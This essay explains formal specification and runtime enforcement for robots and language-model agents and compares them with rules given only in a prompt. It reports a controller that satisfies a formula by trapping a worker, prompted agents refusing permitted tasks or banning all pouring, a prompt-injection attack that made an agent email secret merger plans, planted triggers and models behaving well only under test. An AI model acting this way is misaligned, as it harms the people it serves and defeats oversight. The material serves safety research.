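Engineers often make an unrealisable formula realisable by adding an assumption, so that it reads "if the environment meets the assumption, then the system meets its requirements". A controller can then satisfy the formula by making the assumption false, as the robot did when it drove up to a worker and violated the assumption that nobody was near.

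This can happen even with an assumption that seems to concern only people. Suppose one end of the aisle is closed for repairs, so people can leave only through the gate at the other end. The engineer assumes that anyone who enters the aisle eventually leaves, and requires every order to lead to a delivery:

G(person_in_aisle → F ¬person_in_aisle) → G(order → F delivered)

A synthesis tool could return a controller that has the robot deliver parcels until somebody walks into the aisle, then park across the gate and stay there. The person can't get out, so the assumption is false and the formula is true, even though the robot never delivers another parcel. The robot also obeys the rule against sharing the aisle, because it is outside the aisle. The tool has made no mistake, because its task was to find any controller that makes the formula true.

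An ordinary vacuity check can miss this. It would replace the delivery requirement with "false" and check whether the assumption fails on every trace. The assumption holds on the traces where nobody enters the aisle, so the check finds no problem. A better test checks whether the people still have a way to keep the assumption true in each state that they and the robot can reach together. They have no way to do so once the robot has parked across the gate.

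The engineer can reword the assumption so that only the people can break it:

G((person_in_aisle ∧ G gate_clear) → F ¬person_in_aisle)

Under this assumption, anyone in the aisle will eventually leave if the gate stays clear. If the robot blocks the gate, the condition is false and the assumption remains true, so the robot still has to deliver. But it could trap someone for an hour between deliveries, so the manager needs a separate rule against blocking the gate while anyone is inside.

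Prohibitions should go outside the implication wherever the robot can obey them unconditionally. If the engineer had put the aisle rule in the second half of the implication, next to the deliveries, a robot that had broken the assumption would also be free to drive into the aisle while the person was there.

Some prohibitions do depend on an assumption. If a is a condition that people are supposed to maintain and g is one that the robot must maintain, the obvious formula is G a → G g. This lets the robot break its own rule today if it can make people break theirs tomorrow. Writing

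g W ¬a

closes that gap, because g must now hold at least until a fails. The robot might still be able to cause the failure itself and be free from then on.

A more thorough remedy is to accept only controllers that always leave the environment able to meet the assumptions made about it. LTL can't express this condition, but special synthesis methods can impose it for restricted kinds of formula. For some floor plans no such controller exists, and the engineer will have to change the assumption or the floor plan.

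### Judging examples instead of formulas

The mistranslated override rule could pass all these checks, because it is satisfiable, a system can easily obey it, and it needn't be vacuous. Finding such an error requires someone who knows what the rule should mean. That person can judge example traces instead of reading the formula, as in Prasad, Austen and colleagues' experiments.

Given two candidate formulas φ₁ and φ₂, a solver can look for a trace that satisfies

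(φ₁ ∧ ¬φ₂) ∨ (¬φ₁ ∧ φ₂)

Any such trace is a distinguishing trace, because one candidate allows it and the other forbids it. Suppose the manager says that the robot may enter the aisle except when someone is in it, and the candidates are

φ₁ = G(¬person_in_aisle → may_enter)
φ₂ = G(person_in_aisle → ¬may_enter)

Suppose a trace has a person in the aisle and the robot has permission to enter. This trace satisfies φ₁ but violates φ₂. The manager rejects it, which rules out φ₁. If the solver finds no trace that distinguishes the two formulas, they mean the same thing and there is no need to ask the manager.

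Comparing n candidates two at a time can take up to n − 1 questions. *Automating Requirements Formalization* (Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues, 2026) presents ARTEMIS, a tool that reduces this number. ARTEMIS looks for a trace that about half of the remaining candidates allow, so that either answer eliminates about half of them. When such traces exist, the number of questions grows only with the logarithm of n. In one of the paper's examples, three questions are enough to choose among nine candidates.

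ARTEMIS also keeps each question small. Its language model first translates the requirement into a restricted form of English in which every phrase has a fixed meaning, and each question then covers one phrase. In a requirement for an aircraft's autopilot, "exceeding sensor limits" might mean "upon", which triggers a response when the limit is first exceeded, or "whenever", which triggers one in every state where it is exceeded. The traces for that choice include only the limit and a single symbol for the response, and omit the sentence's other conditions, such as whether the pilot is in control.

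Mendoza and colleagues tested ARTEMIS on 218 requirements from fields including aviation, medical ventilators and robotics. They counted a translation as successful if at least one of ten candidates matched a formula that experts considered plausible. By this measure, ARTEMIS was 1.57 times as accurate as the best earlier method with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 1.43 times with GPT-4.1. On the more complex robotics requirements, no earlier method using GPT-4.1 translated any correctly, while ARTEMIS translated 38% correctly.

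ARTEMIS also needed fewer traces than LTLTalk, an earlier tool that compares candidates in pairs. It reduced the number of traces by a factor of 1.74 on average and 10.83 at most. The average was low because many requirements had few candidates to tell apart. For requirements with more than ten candidates, the average factor was 2.52. The longest session took 11 traces with ARTEMIS and 93 with LTLTalk. ARTEMIS took 19 seconds on average to find the traces, and about 40 minutes in the worst case.

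In these sessions a program, not a person, answered each question according to an expert's formula, so the results give only the number of questions, not how hard they are or how often people get them wrong. That number also excludes an earlier step in which the user confirms that the tool has divided the sentence correctly.

Distinguishing traces only let a user choose among the available candidates. For 14% of the requirements, the model hadn't produced an acceptable formula after 1,000 attempts. Mendoza and colleagues added the experts' formulas to the candidates before they counted traces, but an ordinary user has no expert's formula to add and could answer every question correctly yet still end up with a wrong formula.

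### Searching every formula up to a given size

Roy and Huang avoid this problem by listing every formula up to a certain size, except redundant forms, and keeping those that fit the user's answers so far. Their program keeps one formula as its current guess and compares it with another from the list. If a trace distinguishes the two, the user labels the trace as acceptable or not, and the program deletes every formula that disagrees with the label. Otherwise, it deletes the second formula without asking the user.

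Their main example is the robot that must deliver each object before it picks up another:

G(pickup → X(¬pickup U deliver))

The user starts by labelling the trace "pickup; deliver" acceptable and a trace with a pickup and a delivery in a single state unacceptable. The program then prompts the user to say whether anything required is missing. The user answers that a delivery should follow a pickup. This answer becomes the hint G(pickup → F deliver), and the program first searches formulas that fit the hint.

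At one point the current guess is G(pickup → F X deliver), which requires some delivery after every pickup but allows several pickups in a row. The rival is the correct formula. The program finds the trace "pickup; pickup; deliver", which satisfies the guess but not the rival. The user rejects the trace, and the rival becomes the new guess. The program stops when no remaining formula differs from its guess. By then the user has labelled 16 traces, including the first two. Without the hint, the user has to label 20.

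Roy and Huang ran the method five times on each of 36 target formulas. When the program compared its guess with all the rivals, every run ended with the right formula or an equivalent one. For the 20 targets where any sequence of events could occur, these runs needed an average of 6.2 labels beyond an initial sample of ten, even though the program sometimes generated more than five million formulas. For the 16 targets set in simulated environments, such as one where a taxi carries a passenger, the average was 2.5.

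The environments needed fewer labels partly because some formulas are equivalent in them. In the taxi simulation, "the passenger is eventually delivered" and "the passenger is picked up and later delivered" agree on every possible trace, since the taxi can't deliver someone it hasn't picked up. Either formula is correct for that simulation. But a formula learned in one warehouse could stop matching the intended request if the layout changes.

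Testing a formula on random runs can miss rare errors. If the formula agrees with the user on 60 random runs in a row, the user can be 95% confident that it is wrong on at most about 5% of such runs. Roy and Huang tested this check on wrong formulas from a quicker version of their method, which stops after comparing the guess with only three rivals. In the simulated environments, 60 random runs exposed only 3 of 135 wrong formulas, and 300 runs exposed 21. The rest disagreed with the target on at most 0.2% of random runs. Safety rules often concern rare events, and a solver can directly find a run where two formulas differ.

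The guarantee holds only if the target is small enough to be on the list. Roy and Huang set the size limit just above the size of the formula they were looking for, but a real user wouldn't know that size. The targets had at most seven parts, counting each operator and each proposition. Raising the limit from eight parts to nine increased one run to 70 seconds and 3.4 gigabytes of memory. The program still finds the target if it uses wrong hints only to decide which rivals to try first, but when it used them to narrow the search, success fell to between 54% and 74%.

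The teacher in these experiments was also simulated, and it labelled every trace correctly. Roy and Huang leave a study with people, and how to handle wrong labels, to future work. In their method, one wrong label permanently deletes the correct formula. Prasad, Austen and colleagues' two-mismatch rule would tolerate one wrong label but needs more questions.

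## Enforcing a formula on an AI agent, compared with prompting the same rule

A formula that has passed all these checks has no effect on a system until an engineer applies it. The engineer can prove that the finished system obeys it, generate a controller from it, train a policy under it, or check the system's actions while it runs.

| Method | What it guarantees | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Proof before deployment | Every trace that the policy can produce in the world model obeys the formula | A world model, and a policy simple enough for the verifier |
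| Synthesis | The same, for a controller that a tool builds from the formula | A world model, and a formula that some controller can satisfy |
| Training under the constraint | Nothing, though violations usually become rarer | A simulator, or another place where violations do no harm |
| Checking at run time | No action that the program recognises as a violation takes effect | Control over every action, and reliable facts about the current state |

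Proof and synthesis offer the strongest guarantees, but engineers can rarely apply them to a large neural network. According to *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for checking information, proving a whole system is currently impractical if it contains a large language model. Engineers can instead use falsification, which Manganaris and colleagues describe as a search for an input that makes the system break its specification. Finding such an input exposes a bug, but failing to find one doesn't prove that the system meets its specification. Synthesis needs no neural network, but *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) explains that it requires a faithful and fairly precise model of the surroundings, which is hard to obtain, and that the calculation becomes too large for complicated machines.

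Checking at run time works with any policy, because the checking program examines only the actions the policy proposes. But a program that can only block actions can't enforce a liveness property. Xiao and colleagues give the example of a rule that a confirmation must eventually follow each refund. No single action breaks this rule, so their program reminds the agent at the end of the session and records a failure if the confirmation still doesn't come.

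### How a shield works

A shield is a program that blocks or replaces actions that would break a specification. The simplest kind blocks an action only if it breaks the rule immediately, which isn't enough for the aisle rule. The robot could enter an empty aisle while a worker is one step away, and once the worker steps in, the robot can't prevent the violation. Alshiekh and colleagues' shield avoids this by working out in advance which actions could lead to a situation where the robot can't prevent a violation.

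Suppose that a person moves at most one cell per step, as before, and that in each step the robot can either drive on by one cell or stand still. Let d be the number of steps the nearest person needs to reach the aisle, so that d = 0 means somebody is in it. The algorithm then has four steps:

1. Combine the world model with the automaton for the rule to make a game. In each turn, the robot chooses an action and the people move in any way the model allows.
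2. Mark every state that breaks the rule. Here these are the states where the robot is in the aisle and d = 0.
3. Mark every other state in which each of the robot's actions could lead to a marked state. Repeat this until there is nothing new to mark.
4. In each unmarked state, allow only the actions that can't lead to a marked state, however the people move.

If the robot is in the last cell of the aisle, it can leave in the next step, so the algorithm marks only d = 0 there. If the robot is in the third cell and d = 1, a person could step in just as it reaches the last cell, and standing still would be no better, so the algorithm marks that state too. Working backwards in this way gives the following result.

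| Robot's position | Marked values of d |
|---|---|
| Fourth and last cell of the aisle | 0 |
| Third cell | 0 and 1 |
| Second cell | 0 to 2 |
| First cell | 0 to 3 |
| Waiting at the entrance | None |

At the entrance with d = 4, driving on could put the robot in the first cell with d = 3, a marked state. The shield removes driving on as an option there until d is at least 5, the same safe distance as in the earlier calculation. It also removes "stand still" when the robot is in the first cell and d = 4, because the robot must keep moving to get out in time. An engineer writing the shield by hand might well have assumed that stopping is always safe.

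The learned policy chooses freely among the remaining actions. At the entrance it might wait, or take the long route if it has learned that the aisle stays busy at that time of day. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield interferes as little as possible, since it removes an action only if the world model allows a violation to follow. In their example, a water tank holds 100 litres, water flows in at up to 2 litres per second, and the valve must stay open for at least three seconds after opening. The shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres.

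An engineer can also put the shield after the policy, where it replaces each unsafe choice with a safe one. This works even for a policy that nobody can retrain. If the policy is still learning, though, it may never learn to avoid unsafe actions, because the shield always corrects them. The engineer then has to leave the shield on after training.

The shield's guarantee holds only if the surroundings behave as modeled. If a worker runs at two cells per step, d can fall from 5 to 3 while the robot enters, which puts the robot in a marked state. Alshiekh and colleagues' algorithm counts every situation the model rules out as a win for the robot, because no shield could plan for all of them.

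### Constraining a robot policy's outputs

Many recent robot policies are large networks trained on huge collections of images and text. Kapoor (2025), in *Specification-Driven Planning for Safe Autonomy*, argues that neither of the usual ways to impose a rule suits them. Retraining is expensive and doesn't guarantee that the policy will follow the rule. Replacing each output that breaks the rule can make the robot behave badly in other ways, because the substitute action ignores what the network learned about the task.

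Kapoor's alternative, SafeDec, applies a formula in signal temporal logic while the network is choosing its next action. It either removes the candidate actions that would break the formula or changes their probabilities, and the network's own probabilities otherwise determine the choice. In one test scene, a robot drove through two forbidden regions on its way to find an alarm clock. With either version of SafeDec, it went around both regions and still reached the clock. So far, the work covers only conditions that must hold at every moment, such as staying out of a region. A rule like "after an alarm, stay stopped until someone resets you" would need an extension to conditional rules, which Kapoor lists as possible future work.

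### Running a rule on an agent's log

For a language-model agent, the actions to check are its tool calls. Suppose a company wants its office assistant to send no file outside the company before a manager approves. This is a precedence rule, like the one about the gate:

¬send_outside W approved

The proposition send_outside is true when a call sends a file to an outside address, and approved is true when the approval system records a manager's decision. The table runs this rule on a short log, next to a stricter rule that requires a separate approval for each file f and recipient r:

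¬send_outside(f, r) W approved(f, r)

| Event | One approval for everything | One approval per file and recipient |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reads the sales report | Allowed | Allowed |
| The agent sends the report to a colleague | Allowed | Allowed |
| The agent tries to send the report to a client | Blocked | Blocked |
| A manager approves sending the report to the client | Rule satisfied for good | Rule satisfied for this file and client |
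| The agent sends the report to the client | Allowed | Allowed |
| The agent tries to send the payroll file to the client | Allowed | Blocked |

The first formula lets the payroll file out because a single approval satisfies it for the rest of the log. Most managers would want the second formula. With either formula, the program has to leave the blocked call out of the trace, or the rule would count as broken from then on. Xiao and colleagues' program does this and sends the agent a message explaining the refusal and, where applicable, what to do first. The agent can then ask for approval and try again.

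Sending nothing never breaks this rule, so the agent always has a safe action. Enforcing the rule therefore doesn't require the kind of backward calculation that the robot's shield uses.

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes an early system for enforcing rules on language-model agents. Each rule names an event, a condition to check and a response. For example, when the agent is about to transfer money and the recipient isn't a family member, the program asks the user to confirm. Xiao and colleagues briefly describe two other systems from the same year. VeriGuard has a language model write the checking code, then formally verifies that code before use. ShieldAgent turns policy documents into probabilistic rules, so it assesses how likely a violation is, whereas the office assistant's formula gives a definite yes or no.

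### How well models follow the same rule in a prompt

*AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a recent model, Claude Sonnet 5, follows policies given only in a prompt, such as spending limits and restrictions on access to other people's records. A second model wrote requests meant to make the agent break the policies. The agent carried out a forbidden call in more than 98% of these cases without the policy, and in 13% to 15% with the policy in its prompt. The prompt also made the agent refuse about 9% of harmless requests.

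Kamath and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes violated policies even in ordinary conversations. It followed a shop's policy in 93% of them and an airline's in 70%. They also wrote 17 conversations in which a shop customer pressed for something the policy forbids. The model followed the policy in only 4 of these and completed the harmful task in 5.

In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that disobeyed its prompt. The agent could read classified files and send email, and the prompt told it not to leak data. A user asked it to summarise an outside document, which contained hidden instructions presented as a mandatory compliance audit. In all five trials, the agent emailed top-secret merger plans to the attacker. The model, GPT-4.1-mini, was small and is now old, so the result doesn't show how often a current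 model would leak data. When Palumbo and colleagues enforced rules about who may receive what, the same model leaked nothing in five trials under each of three rule sets, and it still completed the harmless version of the task every time.

Facts in a prompt can also fail to restrain a model. In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported on replays of a test in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had attacked a real software project. Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower its attack rate. This is weaker evidence about explicit rules, because the added sentence stated a fact and did not forbid anything. But a developer who adds such a fact may find that the model doesn't draw the obvious conclusion from it.

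### What enforcement changes

Several experiments compare stating a rule in the prompt with enforcing it through a program that can block the agent's tool calls. Xiao and colleagues used procedures from seven kinds of customer service, including banking and library services. Palumbo and colleagues tested an approval rule similar to the office assistant's: agents needed a supervisor's approval before querying a US government database of drug labels. They also tested an airline's booking policy, as did Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) in *Reason Less, Verify More*.

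| Test | Model | Policy kept, prompt only | Policy kept, enforced | Tasks completed, prompt only | Tasks completed, enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop, Kamath and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93% | 100% | 77% | 80% |
| Airline, Kamath and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70% | 100% | 42% | 44% |
| Seven services, Xiao and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 98% | 64% | 90% |
| Drug labels, Palumbo and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | 0 of 15 runs | 15 of 15 runs | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
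| Airline, Palumbo and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | – | – | 75% | 82% |
| Airline, Reddy and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | – | – | 61% | 72% |

The perfect scores for keeping the policy are almost guaranteed, because the program allows only calls that fit the encoded rules. The last two columns are more informative. They show that enforcement left success unchanged or raised it in these tests, even though repeated refusals could have kept the agent from finishing some of its work.

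Reddy and colleagues' experiment suggests why blocking forbidden commands helps. The airline's booking software carries out any well-formed command, including a cancellation that the policy forbids. With the small model GPT-4o mini, 78% of the failed tasks ended with wrong data in the system and no error message, so the agent had no sign of the mistake. When a check blocks the command, the agent learns of the mistake and can correct it. The improvement came mostly from tasks where a check blocked a command. Extra checks added little where the software already refused forbidden commands.

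In Xiao and colleagues' test, putting the written procedure in the prompt made the model avoid nearly all the forbidden tasks, but it also began to refuse permitted ones. Without the procedure, the model had completed 91% of the permitted tasks and carried out most of the forbidden ones. With it, refusals increased as tasks involved more conditions, and the model completed only 18% of permitted tasks with ten or more. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, avoided 45% of the forbidden tasks with the prompt, while enforcement still stopped 98%. Two of the three researchers work for Sponsio Labs, the company whose software they built on, so they have an interest in the result. Newer models would probably handle long procedures better.

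The gains aren't universal. In Palumbo and colleagues' airline test, GPT-5.2 improved from 63% to 78%, but Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview fell from 83% to 81%. Reddy and colleagues ran their GPT-5.2 test only once, with five attempts at each task, and call the result suggestive.

Checking a call adds little time or expense. Palumbo and colleagues' program typically reached a decision in less than a millisecond, and in their airline and shop tests enforcement added less than 7% to the running time and less than 4% to the price of using the models. Enforcement adds more when an agent has to try again. In the drug-label test, the agents usually made the forbidden query first, received a refusal, asked for approval and repeated the query, which raised the average price of a run from 5.9 to 7.1 cents. Kamath and colleagues' system makes the model generate a new call whenever one breaks the rules. With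 the open model Qwen3-32B, it took 44% longer than an unrestricted agent. These figures exclude the work of writing the rules and checking that they mean what the company intended.

A rule is worth keeping in the prompt even when it is also enforced. An agent that knows about the approval rule can ask for approval first and avoid the refusal. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) calls a rule that exists only in a prompt a "Pretty Please" policy, and recommends such text for guiding a model but not for enforcement. Palumbo and colleagues kept the airline's written policy in the prompt in both conditions, so their result shows what enforcement adds to a prompt.

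### What a monitor can't see

A program that checks tool calls can evaluate only the events it receives. Xiao and colleagues also replayed recorded attacks that used instructions hidden in emails or web pages. Of the attacks their program missed, 82% involved no harmful tool call. Some of these made the agent give the user a false answer, and others only diverted it from its task. In the other 18%, the agent made a harmful call with values that looked legitimate.

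The facts available to a rule matter as much as its logic. When Kamath and colleagues tested AgentSpec on the shop's policy with Qwen3-32B, the agent followed the policy 84% of the time, up from 38% with no enforcement. They note that systems like AgentSpec can't refer to data inside the tools, such as which customer owns an order. Kamath and colleagues were comparing AgentSpec with their own system, but *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) similarly concludes from recorded attacks that gaps in the record can limit a formal check as much as gaps in its rule language.

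The agent must also be unable to bypass or change the checking program. Palumbo and colleagues' guarantee assumes that their software intercepts every relevant action and correctly records what influenced each one. They exclude any policy that would let an agent change the rules or the checking program. An office assistant with permission to edit every file on the server might also be able to edit the approval rule.

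### Rules about what a text means

The rule about files doesn't stop the office assistant from copying the payroll figures into the body of an ordinary email. To prevent that, a program has to judge what the email contains. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026) describes a small test that paired a temporal check on approvals with a program that searched reports for forbidden text. The temporal check couldn't detect the text, and the search didn't catch missing or outdated approvals. Together they blocked all six unsafe attempts and no safe ones.

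Searching for a fixed piece of text is easy, but an agent can describe somebody's salary in countless ways. Recognising them all takes a learned judge, which can make mistakes. Shang and colleagues trained a model to compare proposed calls with written policies. After ten rounds of training, it still let through about 8% of the attacks and blocked 6% to 7% of the harmless requests. Claude Sonnet 5 with the policy in its prompt did worse on both measures. *SafePyramid* (2026) reports that nearly all the models it tested became worse at applying a written policy once it contained exceptions and conditions.

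A company can still use such a judge inside a formula to decide whether an outgoing email contains payroll data. The rule is then only as reliable as the judge, as with the detector that looks for people in the aisle.

### When blocking prevents legitimate work

Strict rules can stop an agent from doing its job. Palumbo and colleagues tested two policies against hidden instructions on a GPT-4o agent with a defence that keeps repeating the user's request. Without either policy, 14.1% of attacks succeeded, and the agent completed 84% of its tasks when nobody attacked it. The stricter policy forbade any consequential action once the agent had read untrusted text. It stopped nearly every attack, but the agent completed only 33% of its tasks, since reading an email and acting on it is a large part of office work. The other policy checked whether the user had asked for each action and where its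 details came from. Under this policy, 0.9% of attacks succeeded, and the agent completed 63% of its tasks.

A badly written rule blocks work without making anyone safer. Of the four checks in Reddy and colleagues' airline test, one was right every time it blocked a call, and another was right for only 5% of the calls it blocked. Because overall results had improved, they didn't notice this until they examined each check separately. When Wang and colleagues asked OpenAI's o1 model to write rules for a household robot, it turned a warning about pouring liquids into a ban on all pouring, which kept the robot from watering the plants. The hand-written rule stopped the robot only if it was about to pour onto something that shouldn't get wet. With hand-written rules, the robot carried out none of the hazardous tasks in the test, and its success on safe tasks fell from 59% to 54%.

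When a rule can't separate good cases from bad ones, the program can ask a person instead of blocking the call. AgentSpec offers this as one of its standard responses. Asking a person suits a transfer to an unfamiliar recipient, which is rare and hard to undo. It would work less well for the office assistant if it sent hundreds of files a day, because a manager would have to read every request.

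## Which requirements to formalise and which to leave in words

Some of the warehouse company's many requirements would make poor formulas. Its requirements include these five: the robot must never share the aisle with a person; the office assistant must not send any file outside the company before a manager approves; the robot should deliver promptly; both systems should be considerate to staff; and neither should do any harm.

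Whether to formalise a requirement or leave it in words depends mostly on whether its terms can be grounded, how bad a single violation would be, and whether the author can list the exceptions.

| Requirement | Can its terms be grounded? | How bad is one violation? | Can the author list the exceptions? | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never share the aisle with a person | Yes, with a detector that sometimes errs | It may injure someone | Yes, if a person declares emergencies | Formula |
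| Send no file outside before approval | Yes, from tool calls and the approval system | Nobody can call the file back | Yes, as standing approvals | Formula |
| Deliver promptly | Yes, with a clock | Slight, and worse the longer the delay | It needs none | Utility function |
| Be considerate to staff | No | Usually slight | No | Words |
| Do no harm | Only in part | Anything up to a death | No | Formulas for particular harms, words for the rest |

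### Sorting the five requirements

The aisle rule concerns positions, which sensors can report. The detector makes mistakes, but a language model following a prompt would rely on the same camera. The exceptions are emergencies, and the engineer doesn't have to foresee each one if the formula includes a proposition that a person controls:

G((in_aisle ∧ person_in_aisle) → emergency_release)

Suppose emergency_release is true only while a supervisor holds down a switch. The robot can enter the aisle to take a defibrillator to a collapsed worker, and the supervisor decides what counts as an emergency. The supervisor must hold the switch until the robot has left the aisle. At night, with no supervisor on duty, the robot stays outside, so the manager has to arrange cover or accept that the robot can't enter even in an emergency.

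The file rule is even easier to formalise, because a program can read the recipient and the approval exactly. If the payroll provider needs the same file every month, a manager can record a standing approval for that file and recipient without changing the formula. Leaving this rule in a prompt would be a mistake, because agents sometimes break prompted rules and a leak cannot be undone.

Prompt delivery is easy to measure, but a deadline is a poor way to formalise it, because a delivery one step late would count the same as one an hour late. The penalty per step in the utility function already makes the robot hurry when nothing more important is at stake. A defibrillator does need a deadline, because a late one may be useless.

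Consideration for staff is the clearest case of a requirement to leave in words. An engineer could forbid the horn near the break room and set a speed limit within three metres of a person. A robot could obey both rules and still park in front of the lockers as the shift ends. A rule about lockers would fix that, but the next complaint would need another rule, with its own propositions to ground and test. "Be considerate to staff" in the planner's prompt covers the lockers even though nobody thought of them. If the model gets it wrong, it will only annoy someone briefly, and the manager can ask the staff every month how the robot is behaving.

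"Do no harm" has the worst combination, because its violations can be severe and its terms are vague. The engineer can replace part of it with narrower rules, such as staying out of an occupied aisle, never blocking a fire exit, and never pressing against anybody with more than a certain force. Each is worth enforcing, but together they don't rule out all harm. A robot could carry a leaking drum of solvent through the canteen without breaking any of them. The general instruction therefore stays in the prompt to cover what the formulas miss.

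Some requirements are severe but can't be grounded even in part. Suppose the office assistant must never send a message that its recipient would find threatening. Both a learned judge and a model with the rule in its prompt would miss some threats. The company can instead require a person to approve every message to an employee, and a program can check that the approval was given. Dalrymple and colleagues call such rules conservative, because obeying them is enough for safety but a system could be safe without obeying them. They block harmless work, so they suit actions that are rare or that the system can do without.

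### The eight levels of safety specification

The table gives all eight levels of Dalrymple and colleagues' scale. The examples are illustrations.

| Level | Safety specification | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | The company trains a robot on past deliveries and switches it on |
| 1 | A pool of people judges how safe the system is | Workers watch test runs and give their verdict |
| 2 | Natural language that a black-box AI interprets | "Be careful around people in the aisle" |
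| 3 | Hand-written formal specifications for limited, tractable properties | The robot and a person are never in the aisle at once |
| 4 | Logic at the top level, with neural networks linking some human concepts to the physical world | No email containing payroll data leaves before approval, with a learned judge of what counts as payroll data |
| 5 | Specifications that AI assembles from parts, all of which people have audited | AI drafts several hundred rules for the building and people check every one |
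| 6 | Hand-written formal specifications for comprehensive properties | A written definition of harm that covers everything the robot might do |
| 7 | A complete encoding of everything people might want, in every context | Nobody has one |

The levels overlap in practice. The aisle rule is at level 3 as a statement about positions, but it resembles level 4 once it depends on a neural network to detect whether a person is there. A company can also use several levels at once, as the warehouse does by enforcing the aisle rule and leaving the instruction to be considerate to staff in the prompt.

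The order ranks approaches by how much safety each would give if it worked, so it is a poor guide to what a company should attempt. The lower levels are much easier to reach, and an ambitious but wrong definition of harm could be worse than three modest rules that hold.

### The case for formalising safety in general AI

The systems so far have had narrow jobs, but Dalrymple and colleagues also want formal specifications for AI systems that could do almost anything, because they doubt that testing can show such systems to be safe. Testers examined ChatGPT in detail for months, but users found ways around its safety precautions within a day of its release. Somebody could also plant a trigger in a model and make it cryptographically hard to find. A system that recognises a test might behave well only during the test. A proof covers every input that the world model allows, including those no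 tester thought of, but it requires a formal specification for the system to meet.

They also make a political argument for specifications, which let outsiders see and object to choices that would otherwise be buried in a company's training data. Countries that distrust each other might agree on limits for AI if each could check the other's compliance, as they have with nuclear weapons. Proofs could also be cheaper in the long run, because a company could reuse a good specification and the tools for checking it, but has to repeat an expensive set of tests for every new model.

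Dalrymple and colleagues admit that the specification is hard to write because "harm" is vague and proxies for it fail when a system optimises for them. They consider several ways round this, but each has a problem. A chatbot could be required never to give advice it believes is harmful, but a verifier would then need a reliable way to read a neural network's beliefs. An AI could learn what people want from their behaviour, but even unlimited data usually fits many sets of preferences, and people can't easily inspect the set the system has learned. A specification could forbid any incentive to influence the outside world, but that rules out most useful work.

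Their reply, to specify the whole system instead of each part, works well for cars and for the warehouse robot, where the outcome that matters is physical and simple. It helps less with a chatbot, because the whole system then includes the reader and whatever the reader does next, and defining when a person has been manipulated is no easier than defining when a sentence is manipulative.

Dalrymple and colleagues also expect better AI to make specifications easier to write, by proposing and criticising them and by finding cases where two candidates give different results. Tools such as ARTEMIS already find such cases for single requirements. Their most practical reply is to start with tasks that need no definition of harm, such as building a machine that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, or AI hardware that works only in a permitted place.

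They add that most other approaches to AI safety need a formal statement too, at least of what the system should optimise. This argument is less persuasive now that companies train models on documents written in ordinary language. Training still uses numbers, but a language model can judge whether an answer fits the document, so nobody has to define "harm" mathematically. Using a document this way is in effect a level 2 specification.

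### Dickson's objections and the replies

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) argues that this programme promises far more than formal methods can deliver in the near term. Dickson criticises the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues and a more sweeping one by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro.

A proof applies to symbols, which may not match the world. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The proof covered bugs in the code but not a faulty transistor or the landing itself. Dickson cites an analysis in which about half of all Mars missions failed and software accounted for roughly 20% of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

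Dickson's main example is a machine that makes DNA to order. Dickson argues that researchers would have to simulate a virus inside a human body for years to prove that no sequence the machine produces could hurt anyone. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Simulating a body would also require detailed data about its starting state. Google researchers' map of about a millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes.

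A commenter on the essay replied that nobody had proposed what Dickson criticises, and quoted Dalrymple and colleagues' much narrower suggestion of machines that provably can't make certain pathogens. But elsewhere in the same paper, Dalrymple and colleagues propose an AI that verifies whether the risk of harmful uses of any given sequence stays below a bound, which is close to what Dickson criticises.

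The two versions differ in the same way as the aisle rule and "do no harm". The narrow rule can be grounded because a program can compare an order with a list of known pathogens. It would miss a dangerous sequence that nobody has listed. The broad rule would cover that sequence, but no program can evaluate the rule.

A useful proof doesn't always need a precise model of people, although Dickson also assumes that it does. The warehouse engineer could assume that workers move at most one cell per step without modelling their brains. A loose assumption can be enough if it covers everything people might do and the robot can stay safe in every case. There is no comparable assumption for misinformation, another of Dickson's examples. A genuine photograph posted out of context can mislead people, so whether it does harm depends on who sees it and what they believe.

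Part of the disagreement is about the word "guarantee". Dickson reads the proposals as promising failure rates of zero and regards anything weaker as an estimate. Dalrymple and colleagues also count an upper limit on the probability of failure, relative to a world model, as a guarantee. They want monitors that check for signs that the model is wrong, and a backup controller that can take over. Dickson is right that such a limit is still only an estimate of what will happen in the world, but it can be very useful, and engineers rely on similar figures for bridges.

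Dickson's last objection is that a buyer can confirm that a proof is valid without knowing whether it describes the machine in front of them. If a chatbot runs on somebody else's servers, the buyer has no machine to inspect. Dalrymple and colleagues had presented easily checked proofs as an advantage, and cited a proposal for hardware that reveals tampering. Ammann now lists matching a proof to a machine among the open questions for ARIA's programme, along with how to prove something about a system without revealing its secrets.

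In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker likes the idea of using AI to write verified software. He or she doubts that it could replace generally capable AI, however, because companies that accepted the restriction would lose to those that didn't. This is a strong objection to requiring proof for any use of AI, but it has little force against a rule that stops an assistant from emailing files, since agents usually completed at least as many tasks when such rules were enforced.

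### Documents that govern models

Developers of the leading chatbots rely heavily on requirements written in words, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution. The Model Spec is prose, and no verifier can check a model against it, although OpenAI has called it a "formal framework".

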